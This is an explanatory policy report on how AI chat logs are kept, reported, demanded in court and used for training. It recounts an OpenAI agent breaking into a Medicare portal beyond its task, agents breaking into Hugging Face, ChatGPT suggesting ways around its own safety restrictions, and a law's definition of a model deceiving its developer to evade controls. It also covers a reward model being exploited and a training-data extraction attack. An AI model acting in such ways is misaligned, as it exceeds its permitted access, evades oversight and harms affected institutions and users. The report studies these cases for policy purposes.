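Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, the deadline is normally 15 days, but 10 for a death and 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider can submit an incomplete first report and add to it later.

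A deployer that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, its reporting duties pass to the deployer, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. This stops an unresponsive provider from blocking a report, but the deployer might have to write it without the provider's logs. Article 73 of the EU AI Act also forbids the provider to alter the system during its investigation in ways that could hide the cause, unless it tells the authorities first. The Article doesn't expressly suspend the scheduled deletion of logs.

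Lawyers could disagree about when Article 73, which covers serious-incident reporting, starts to apply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date. *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, by the law firm Steptoe, notes that the postponement does not move the dates of obligations it doesn't address, and Article 73 is outside the postponed sections. However, Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says that serious-incident reporting will start in December 2027 and August 2028, along with the other rules for high-risk systems. The bank's reading is more practical, because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are among those postponed, and until they apply it is hard to say who would have to report.

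Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty under the Act to document serious incidents and report them without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets out how they can comply. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, developers that sign the code commit to tracking relevant information throughout a model's life. This commitment could cover incidents that the high-risk rules do not, but it does not require developers to store every conversation for six months.

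California's SB 53, a 2025 law for developers of frontier models, likewise sets deadlines for reporting incidents but no minimum period for keeping conversation logs. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York has adopted the same definition of an incident.

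The definition is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries from a loss of control over a model or from stolen model weights. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Such deception can require a report before anyone is harmed, whereas Article 73 does not require a report until harm has occurred.

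Priya's leak would not meet the definition. In Europe, the GDPR would normally require the shop to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the leak, unless the leak was unlikely to put anyone at risk. But the shop would not learn of the leak until day 45, so the deadline would not preserve any evidence deleted before then.

### OpenAI's breach of a Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It was running on an internal model in training, without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). The agent had no outside user or deployer. Australian officials could examine their own servers, but only OpenAI had the record of what the agent had set out to do.

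Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent, assigned to research medical spending, first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. It then broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. Documents released in the Australian parliament show that news of the breach spread slowly.

| Date in Australia | What happened | Days after the breach |
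|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The news has reached the prime minister's office | 92 |

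OpenAI discovered the breach when it reviewed billions of training and evaluation runs after its agents broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face in July. If it had deleted the logs of those runs after 30 days, it would probably have found nothing from June. The breach is therefore good evidence for keeping agents' logs for more than 30 days, particularly when the logs come from a developer's own tests and contain few private conversations.

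Once OpenAI knew, it could decide when to tell Australia and how much to say. It waited about four weeks, then wrote to an address that Services Australia uses for tip-offs from the public. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). OpenAI accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, and apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

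Companies shouldn't wait for a complete account before reporting an incident. The agency could have started checking its portal in August with just the date and the name of the affected system. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that companies send a first report early, mark each detail as known, estimated or unknown, and follow up later.

OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information. The agency could check its own servers for signs of such access, but it depended on OpenAI for an account of what the agent had done. OpenAI offered to brief the agency and provide supporting evidence. An affected organisation should have a right to that evidence, including the relevant part of the log, whether or not the company offers it.

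SB 53 and the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems probably wouldn't have forced OpenAI to report sooner, since the agent was an internal model, the portal was in Australia and nobody was hurt. Even a 15-day deadline counted from 12 August would have brought the email forward by only two weeks. Most of the delay came before OpenAI noticed the breach in its logs, so reviewing agents' logs within days of each run would have saved more time than a reporting deadline.

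## When courts, police, regulators and families seek the logs

OpenAI decided for itself when to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, but courts and police can force a company to act. A judge can order it to stop deleting conversations or to give them to the other side in a lawsuit, and police can get a search warrant for them. These orders bind whoever stores the logs, even if users were promised deletion or privacy.

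Suppose Daniel decides that his employer pushed him out because of his depression, and he sues in the United States. Once the employer can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it must keep records that the case may need, even if its own schedule says to delete them. This duty is called a legal hold. Daniel's lawyers can then demand Ana's draft letter through discovery, the stage at which each side must give the other relevant evidence. The employer has to produce anything in its "possession, custody or control", including the copy in its compliance logs, even after Ana has deleted the chat from her screen. If she used her personal account, the lawyers would ask her for the chat. Daniel might also first learn of the conversation through discovery.

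Lawyers already obtain chatbot logs for lawsuits. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) describes a teenager who sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube over social media addiction. The companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, in which he had asked what his father meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement.

### The order to keep deleted chats

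The largest dispute over conversation logs began as a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that OpenAI had trained its models on millions of articles without permission and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced them. Other publishers and authors filed similar suits, which the courts combined in New York. OpenAI's main defence is fair use, a rule in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission.

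The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it repeated their work. In January 2025 they asked the court to stop OpenAI from deleting the logs. They suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall were especially likely to delete the chat afterwards. OpenAI called that speculation and said it had no technology for keeping only the conversations that mentioned the publishers' articles.

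On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete. The order's main paragraph, which Willison quotes in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, applied even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, but not Enterprise or Edu accounts. It also covered API customers, except those with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to keep.

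OpenAI objected that the order forced it to abandon long-standing privacy norms and break its promises to users. District judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection in June. According to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*, he suggested that OpenAI's user agreement already allowed it to keep data for a legal process. That is a fair reading of the contract, but few users who deleted a chat would have expected it to be kept because of a newspaper's lawsuit.

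OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that the court approved two weeks later. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still requires OpenAI to keep the chats it had already saved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI must also keep saving chats from accounts linked to a list of websites chosen by the publishers, wherever the users live. OpenAI may therefore still have a chat that a person in Ohio deleted in July 2025, but it is free to delete the same chat from a person in Dublin.

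### Twenty million conversations, then 88 million

The publishers also wanted to examine logs. According to OpenAI's account of the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, they first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, in May 2025. By July they were asking for 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million, which the publishers accepted while reserving the right to ask for more. In October, according to the National Law Review, OpenAI proposed instead to search those 20 million conversations for keywords and hand over only the ones that involved the publishers' work.

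Wang refused, and her *Order* of 7 November 2025 directed OpenAI to produce all 20 million chats. She held that OpenAI had failed to explain why two safeguards were inadequate: its own removal of identifying details from the chats, and a protective order, which restricts who may see the evidence and how they may use it. She also cited a music publishers' case in California in which a judge had ordered Anthropic to produce an entire sample of five million records.

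OpenAI appealed to Stein, arguing in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that the publishers had conceded that more than 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with their claims. By that figure, fewer than 2,000 of the 20 million conversations would be relevant, and the rest belonged to people who had no part in the lawsuit. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) objected that nobody had asked or even notified these people, and that Wang trusted anonymisation too much.

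Stein confirmed the order on 5 January 2026. He found that Wang had adequately balanced users' privacy against the relevance of the chats, the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. She had relied on the sample's reduced size and the two safeguards. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), so the sample was about one in a thousand at most. The judges also held that chats without any of the publishers' text could still be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence.

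The relevance argument has some merit. OpenAI had told the public that ChatGPT's copying of articles was "a rare bug", and nobody can measure how rare something is by collecting only the cases in which it happened. But opposing lawyers didn't need all the conversations to learn the rate. A neutral expert could have searched the full sample, reported the counts and handed over the matches. That would have answered much of the publishers' question while exposing far fewer people.

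Techdirt's worry about anonymisation is also supported by precedent. In 2006 the internet company AOL published search histories with the names removed, and New York Times reporters identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. AOL's data was public, whereas the protective order limits these chats to people working on the case. OpenAI says it also set up access controls to prevent the Times from copying or printing irrelevant data. Those limits probably protect users more than removing names does.

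OpenAI tried to remove more than names from the logs, which caused a new dispute. The AI tool it used made over 19 billion redactions, nearly 1,000 per conversation, and Wang called the result unusable. OpenAI produced a less redacted version in January 2026.

On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, leaving her reasons for a later opinion. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the logs dated from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing books and articles, so copying would be easier to find in them. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes the chats as anonymous and "recently discovered", and reports that the parties would discuss privacy protections at a confidential settlement conference. The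 users could not attend or find out what protections the parties had agreed on.

| Order | Chats covered | Chats left out |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025: keep | Consumer, Team and API chats that OpenAI would otherwise delete | Enterprise and Edu accounts; customers with zero data retention |
| November 2025, confirmed January 2026: hand over | 20 million consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024, without identifying details | Deleted, temporary and Enterprise chats |
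| March 2026: hand over | 88 million anonymous chats from before the filter | Chats from after the filter |

The exclusions in the second row, which the law firm Anderson Kill describes, are awkward for the publishers, who had insisted that OpenAI keep deleted chats. The sample of 20 million chats contained no deleted ones and ended six months before the order to keep them.

### The fight over what OpenAI deleted

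The publishers blame OpenAI for the gaps in the evidence. In a July 2026 motion for sanctions (News Plaintiffs, 2026), they allege that OpenAI deleted billions of consumer chats after the Times sued, destroyed nearly all its API logs, and compressed tens of billions of other chats so that nobody could search them. They also allege that it continued deleting after May 2025. More than a million chats chosen for the 20-million-chat sample, about 5% of it, disappeared before OpenAI produced it, so OpenAI had to substitute others. The publishers want the judge to tell the jury about the deletions and to treat it as established that the logs would have shown systematic copying.

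The motion gives only one side's case, and redactions hide most of the testimony it relies on. But Wang herself said at a hearing in February 2026 that there was an ongoing issue about "how and whether" OpenAI had complied with her order.

The publishers' most important allegation for users is that OpenAI had already removed identifying details from 78 million conversations and could search them. If they are right, OpenAI could have kept only the chats that quoted news articles and deleted the rest, avoiding much of the harm to privacy. A developer that wants to protect its users from broad legal holds should therefore build a way to find and preserve a narrow set of logs before anyone sues.

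Corporate customers avoided most of this. According to the publishers, OpenAI told the court that it did not have possession, custody or control of Enterprise logs. Courts can still reach logs stored with the deployer, but plaintiffs have to seek them from the deployer. A bank that stores its own logs therefore has some protection from lawsuits against OpenAI but none from lawsuits against the bank itself.

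### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia, for worrying content. OpenAI banned the account but did not alert the police, because it concluded that the chats did not show a credible and imminent plan to hurt anyone. Van Rootselaar kept using ChatGPT through a second account. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, and then herself. Another 27 people were injured.

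Survivors, victims' families and the government of British Columbia have sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California. They allege negligence and say ChatGPT engaged with Van Rootselaar's violent fantasies. The magazine Mother Jones reported in the autumn that the chatbot had suggested ways around its own safety restrictions.

According to La Presse Canadienne's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026), the province's privacy commissioner separately asked OpenAI for information about its policies and its applications' interactions with Van Rootselaar. OpenAI did not comply, so the commissioner's office opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce the information. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order. The investigation concerns how ChatGPT uses personal data in its replies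 and whether that use is appropriate, including the possibility that replies influence what people do.

OpenAI and Altman asked the California court to keep the chats sealed. The plaintiffs already had them, so the dispute was over public access. On 3 December 2026, district judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused the request, allowing only narrow redactions. US courts presume that the public may see court records, and she found that the defendants had not given specific, compelling reasons for secrecy, as The Canadian Press reports in *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

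OpenAI had cited the continuing police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law as reasons for secrecy. Corley answered that the police had not asked for it and the province opposed it. OpenAI was in an odd position because it was invoking the province's privacy law in California while fighting an order from the province's privacy commissioner in British Columbia.

OpenAI also relied on the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law that bars certain online services from disclosing the contents of users' communications. Corley found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT, which is narrower than ruling that it does not apply. Another court could decide differently after fuller argument. The Act covers services that let people send messages and services that store or process data for the public. A chatbot fits the first group poorly, because users are writing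 to a machine the company runs, but it might fit the second.

The Act contains no exception for subpoenas in civil lawsuits, so people who sue usually have to get emails from the person who wrote them instead of from Google. If the Act covers chatbots, Daniel's lawyers could not get Ana's personal chats from OpenAI without consent from someone entitled to give it. Otherwise, OpenAI would have to rely on weaker arguments about relevance and privacy to withhold them.

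Corley set the release of the chats for 8 December. As of 6 December the court had not released them, and the public knew them mainly from the press. Corley held back the chats that included advice on making explosives or other weapons, and gave the parties 14 days to meet about a proposal for filing them under seal. But she rejected the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, because ChatGPT's replies to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems were central to the case.

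### What OpenAI now tells the police

Altman apologised to the town in the spring for not alerting the police. In February, OpenAI had told the Canadian government in a letter that it had loosened its test for referrals. A user no longer has to reveal a target, a method and a time before OpenAI will contact the police. Under the new rules, it would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. OpenAI also promised the Canadian police a direct contact. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also pledged to get better at detecting banned users who return.

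Referring a user to law enforcement can work. TechSpot describes a Florida case in which OpenAI contacted the FBI about a user who repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend. Local police found her and learned that he had been sending her anonymous messages. He pleaded guilty to stalking and making electronic threats, and received eight years' probation.

A lower threshold will also send police to the homes of more people who were writing fiction or venting. OpenAI has not said how often it makes referrals. Outsiders would need that number, and the share of referrals that turned out to be real threats, to judge whether the new threshold is right. In a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the attacker's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

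Police also seek logs from OpenAI, which disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to governments in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. That number is small for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but it excludes chats that police read on a suspect's own phone. OpenAI's policy is to require a search warrant or its equivalent before it discloses the content of chats. Most warrants seek the chats of a known user, but in October 2025 Forbes reported on one in which US investigators already knew two harmless prompts a suspect had typed and asked OpenAI to identify the suspect.

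The policy matters because constitutional protection for chat logs is uncertain. The US Supreme Court held in the 1970s that people generally lose their expectation of privacy in information they give to a company, such as bank records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it declined to extend that rule to long-term phone location records, holding that police normally need a warrant for them because they reveal so much about a person's life. Chat histories are at least as revealing, so courts should treat them the same way, but the Supreme Court has not ruled on this.

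### Lawyers, chatbots and privilege

Legal privilege keeps certain confidential conversations, such as those between a client and a lawyer, out of court. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a finance executive charged with fraud tried to claim it for his conversations with Claude. He had used the chatbot on his own initiative to work out possible defences, and later gave the results to his lawyers. Federal agents found the documents when they seized his devices, so they did not need to request them from Anthropic.

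Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could use the documents. Claude is not a lawyer, and sharing an unprivileged document with a lawyer afterwards does not make it privileged. Rakoff also found that the executive could not reasonably expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's consumer privacy policy allowed the company to collect prompts and replies, train on them and disclose them to the authorities. The work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit, did not protect the documents either, because the executive's lawyers had not told him to use Claude. Rakoff suggested that the result might have been different if they had.

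In the same month, a magistrate judge in Michigan gave a user's chats more protection in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. A woman suing her former employer without a lawyer had used ChatGPT to prepare her case, and the employer wanted the chats. The judge protected them as work product, reasoning that ChatGPT is a tool and that using it did not disclose her thinking to her opponent. The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because a person without a lawyer prepares her own case and work-product protection survives most disclosures to people other than the opponent.

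Under Rakoff's reasoning, a clause in consumer terms that lets a developer train on chats can also weaken a claim that the chats were confidential, which users are unlikely to foresee. A law firm whose contract forbids training and limits retention has a stronger claim. People who can afford business accounts and lawyers may therefore keep more of their chats confidential than people who use a free chatbot because they can't afford either.

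During the dispute over deleted chats in June 2025, Altman wrote that society might need an "AI privilege" and that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. The historian Nils Gilman made a fuller case for such a privilege in The New York Times that November. He would protect conversations in which someone seeks advice or works through emotions, but with a duty to warn others of serious threats, like the one many therapists have.

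There is a good argument for some protection, because people with medical or legal worries will tell a chatbot less, or get worse help, if they expect an opponent's lawyer to read the conversation. But chatbot companies do not have a lawyer's duties of loyalty and confidentiality. A privilege without those duties would restrict courts while leaving the company free to read the chats for its own purposes.

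An AI privilege could also protect the developer instead of the user. If OpenAI could have claimed privilege over Van Rootselaar's chats, it could have withheld the main evidence of how its product behaved. Legislators who create an AI privilege should therefore give it only to users and lift it when a case concerns harm the chatbot allegedly caused. They could also limit it to conversations about health or law, although a judge might have to read a chat to decide whether it qualified.

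### After a user's death

When a user dies, relatives depend on the chat logs they can open themselves. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents looked through his phone for an explanation and found months of conversations with ChatGPT, which filled more than 3,000 printed pages. They sued OpenAI that August and could quote the chatbot's replies in their complaint. OpenAI denies responsibility. It said that the excerpts lacked context and that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also said it would give the court the full transcripts under seal.

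The family of Suzanne Adams had much less of the chat history. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and himself in Connecticut in August 2025. He had posted videos of some of his ChatGPT conversations, in which the chatbot appeared to support his delusion that people were plotting against him. Adams's estate sued in December and said that OpenAI had refused to provide the complete history, including conversations from the days before the killing.

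OpenAI had all the conversations in both cases. It could use the logs to defend itself against the Raines, while Adams's estate had to sue without knowing what most of the logs contained. Discovery should give families access once a lawsuit is under way, but a family may need the logs to find out whether it has a case.

Most US states have adopted a model law on executors' access to a dead person's online accounts. It gives an executor the content of private communications only if the person had consented, but makes other digital files available by default unless the person or a court said otherwise. Its definition of communications follows the Stored Communications Act, so executors may have a stronger right to a dead user's chats if that Act does not cover ChatGPT. Adams's estate would not benefit, because the account was her son's. In Europe, the GDPR does not cover the dead, and each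 country makes its own rules.

Relatives should not get automatic access to a user's chats, because some people tell a chatbot things they cannot tell their families. Chatbot companies could let users name someone who may read their chats after they die, as Apple and Google already do for their accounts. If the user made no choice, a judge could review the log privately and release the parts that bear on the death. The families of people harmed by a user should be able to use the same procedure, because the user is unlikely to have named them.

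### The cost of deleting early

Short retention is the surest protection against all these demands. OpenAI could not hand over the conversations of customers with zero data retention, however broad Wang's order was. A company normally does nothing wrong by deleting logs on a fixed schedule before it has reason to expect a lawsuit. The 2025 hold is a strong argument for keeping less, because it covered people who had never heard of the lawsuit.

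Early deletion can deprive victims and their families of evidence. OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's first account about eight months before the shooting. If it had deleted the chats after 30 days, the families could not have shown what its staff saw when they decided not to call the police. Even the six-month minimum retention period that the EU AI Act sets for high-risk systems would have expired before the shooting. The Raines had their evidence because Adam had not deleted his chats. If he had used temporary chats, his parents would have found no record of them on his phone.

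These cases support keeping conversations for only a short time by default, and much longer for the few accounts that a developer bans over possible violence. Two years would have been long enough in the Tumbler Ridge case, and Anthropic has kept flagged conversations for that long. Staff should not be able to open these logs for training or general research, and a user who was banned by mistake should be able to appeal and have the chats deleted.

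Longer retention for banned accounts would not have helped the Raines or Adams's estate, since OpenAI had banned neither user. In cases like theirs, a developer could freeze an account's logs when a relative, an executor or the police report a death connected to it, and keep them until a judge decides who may read them. A freeze preserves only what still exists, so it would save little if the user had relied on temporary chats and the family took more than a month to learn about the account.

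## How logs become training data, and what consent and deletion can reach

When Ana deletes her letter to Daniel, this removes the stored chat but doesn't change a model that OpenAI has already trained on it. She therefore has less control the further the letter has moved from storage into training.

### From a stored chat to a changed model

A developer first trains a model on a huge amount of text, much of it from the web. Chats usually come in later, during post-training, which adjusts how the model answers people. In *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), Meta describes this stage in unusual detail, explaining how it improved the chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 versions.

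Users produce far more chats than Meta can train on, so software selects some of them. It removes chats that fail privacy or safety checks, then drops chats that closely resemble others. It also adjusts the mix, for example by limiting each character to 3% of the conversations. Dropping near-duplicates makes unusual chats a larger share of those that remain. That should help the model with rare requests, but unusual chats are also the easiest to trace to a person.

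The privacy check searches for "high-risk identifiers" using fixed rules and models. Annotators then read the selected chats, choose the better of two replies, rewrite bad ones and mark unnecessary refusals. Meta also records what users do, such as whether they react with a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes.

Annotators can't rate millions of replies, so Meta trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each reply a score, r. The probability that an annotator prefers reply A to reply B is then

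P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the annotators' choices as well as possible.

Meta then changes the chatbot itself in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the chatbot learns to imitate good replies. To get these replies, Meta takes a real user's prompt, generates several new replies and keeps the highest-scoring one if it is good enough. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. A user's prompt can therefore shape the chatbot even if Meta discards the reply the user received.

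Finally, Meta typically gives a new version to about 10% of users for a week. Seven of the eight versions it tested after the public launch increased both how regularly people used the characters and how much active users did with them. In the exception, active users' engagement fell by 2.9%, even though the reward model had scored the new version's replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on user chats. Training had exploited errors in the reward model. Meta now treats a rate above 65% in these comparisons as a warning.

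Training a safety classifier is simpler. Reviewers label chats as violations or harmless, and training adjusts the classifier until its scores match the labels. The classifier produces a score instead of text, so it cannot reproduce someone's letter for a stranger to read.

### Learning from what users write next

Users often complain about replies, though few rate them. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, sorted the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. Only 1.25% of the messages expressed praise, while 26.5% asked for another attempt and gave a correction or clarification.

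Jin and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, turned these conversations into training data in two ways. If a user had asked for more detail, a model rewrote its earlier reply to add it and was then trained to prefer the rewrite. For requests without a useful follow-up, software summarised the user's past chats into a short profile. The model then wrote 64 replies, and a reward model picked the best and worst for a person with that profile.

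Ten people compared each method's replies with those of the original model, a small version of Meta's Llama, and preferred the first method's 72.6% of the time and the second's 74.0%. Users' corrections were often unhelpful or even harmful, and in an automated comparison the first method gained 23.4 percentage points with a quality filter but only 2.5 without one. The profiles also require a developer to know which chats came from the same person, which makes it harder to protect users by separating chats from accounts.

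Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without ratings or a reward model. In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only a yes or no. The model says yes and adds an unnecessary explanation, and the user complains. The software then asks the same model how likely each word of its reply would have been if it had seen the complaint first. The training signal for each word is

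log (probability with the complaint / probability without it)

Suppose the complaint lowers the probability of an unnecessary word from 60% to 6%. The training signal is the natural logarithm of the ratio, 0.1, which is about −2.3, so training makes that word less likely. After training on 14,000 WildChat conversations, an eight-billion-parameter model improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on a common test of chat quality. A smaller model gained 8.2 points on that test but lost 1.2 points on difficult maths and coding prompts.

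Under this method, a user can train a model just by complaining to it. Consent rules that cover only thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons would not apply to those complaints.

Cursor, which makes programming tools, already trains on users' reactions almost continuously. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company can release a new version of its Composer model every five hours. In their tests, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.3% more often, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. At one release every five hours, a company that took 30 days to delete a chat could release 144 new versions before deleting it.

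### How well removing names hides people

According to Nie and colleagues, Meta's privacy check keeps annotation and training free of information that could identify anyone. That is a strong claim, because AI agents can now identify many people from text that contains no names.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of the forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers summarised each person's posts, removed names, usernames and links, and gave the summary to an agent with web search. The agent identified 226 people, or 67%, and named the wrong person in 25 cases. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. These users were easier to find than most, since they had made no effort to hide.

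Interviews are more like chatbot conversations. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews, with some details redacted, in which an AI system asked people about their use of AI at work. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) found that 24 of the 125 interviews with scientists mentioned published work. An LLM agent matched six of the 24 to specific publications, taking about four minutes and spending less than 50 cents on each. Lermen and colleagues later tried to identify the people in 33 of the interviews. They identified nine scientists, though they could not confirm every match.

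Anthropic told Li that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". That answers whether they consented to publication, but a user who agrees to training on "de-identified" chats has agreed to something different.

The scientists could be identified because they had described their research both in the interview and in public. Daniel's sick leave probably isn't described on the web, but a company with its own records about him could still recognise him. A developer should therefore have someone try to identify the people in a sample of chats, using both web search and the developer's own data, before it treats the chats as anonymous.

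### What deletion reaches

Removing identifying details can also prevent a developer from fulfilling a deletion request. If OpenAI separates Ana's letter from her account before copying it into a training set, it may not be able to find the copy when she deletes the original. A developer could keep a coded link between the copy and her account in a separate system until training starts. That carries some privacy risk, but it could help the developer find and delete the copy.

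| When Ana deletes the chat | What the developer can remove | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Before selection | The chat | Nothing in the training set |
| After copying into a training set | The chat, and the copy if it can find it | Copies it can no longer link to her |
| After annotation | The chat, the copy and the ratings | Rewritten replies in other datasets |
| After training | The stored data | What the reward model and chatbot learned |
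| After the chatbot writes data for a newer model | The stored data | What both chatbots learned |

A model can memorise training text and repeat it. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered more than 600 memorised passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Some contained names, phone numbers and addresses. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues told ChatGPT to repeat one word forever, which sometimes made it produce training text instead. They extracted more than 10,000 passages for about $200.

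Larger models memorise more of their training data, and text that appears in it many times is more likely to be memorised. Ana's letter probably appears once, so a model is unlikely to reproduce it word for word. A model is more likely to reproduce a confidential paragraph that hundreds of employees paste into their chats.

A model learns mostly general patterns from a chat, rather than memorised passages. Ana's letter, together with thousands of similar ones, might slightly change how the model writes to people who are ill. Those changes are spread across billions of parameters, so a developer cannot simply locate the ones that came from her letter and remove them.

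**Unlearning.** The surest way to remove the letter's influence is to retrain the model without it, but doing this for every request would be far too expensive. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes a method that requires less retraining. A developer splits the data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model that was trained on it. But this method gives up much of the advantage of training one large model on all the data.

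Other methods adjust a finished model so that it stops producing the unwanted text, but they can hide knowledge without removing it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested several in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024). After unlearning designed to preserve their general abilities, models retained 21% of the targeted knowledge on average. When the researchers compressed the models by storing each parameter less precisely, a routine way to save memory, the figure rose to 83%.

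A developer can also filter a chatbot's replies to block a particular passage. This would protect Daniel from a stranger who asks the chatbot about him, but not from someone who obtains the model without the filter.

**Orders to delete models.** Regulators can require a company to delete the model as well as the data. Everalbum, a photo storage app, developed facial recognition using its users' photos and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. In a 2021 settlement, the US Federal Trade Commission required it to delete those photos, along with the models and algorithms it had built from users' photos and videos. In a December 2024 opinion, the EU's data protection authorities said they could order a company to erase unlawfully used data or, if necessary and proportionate, the model itself.

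Such orders can deter a company from ignoring consent across its service, but they won't help one person much. A regulator is unlikely to respond to Ana's letter by ordering a company to delete a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use. A more realistic order would require the developer to return to a version of the model from before it was trained on chats, and repeat the later training without the unlawful data. This would work only if developers kept that version and a record of which chats they used.

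### A limit on each user's influence

A developer can limit what a model learns from any one person before training starts. The strongest formal version of this is user-level differential privacy. A training procedure M satisfies it if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here D is a training set that includes all of Ana's chats, and D′ is the same set without any of them. M(D) is the model that results from training on D, and Pr is the probability over the random choices in training. S is any set of models that training could produce, such as those that would reveal Daniel's diagnosis when asked about him. The condition must hold for every user and every S, and also with D and D′ swapped.

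The number e is about 2.718. The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much Ana's chats can change the probability of any result. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) calls ε the privacy budget. A smaller ε protects people better but requires more noise. The parameter δ (delta) loosens the guarantee slightly, and developers normally set it well below one divided by the number of people in the data.

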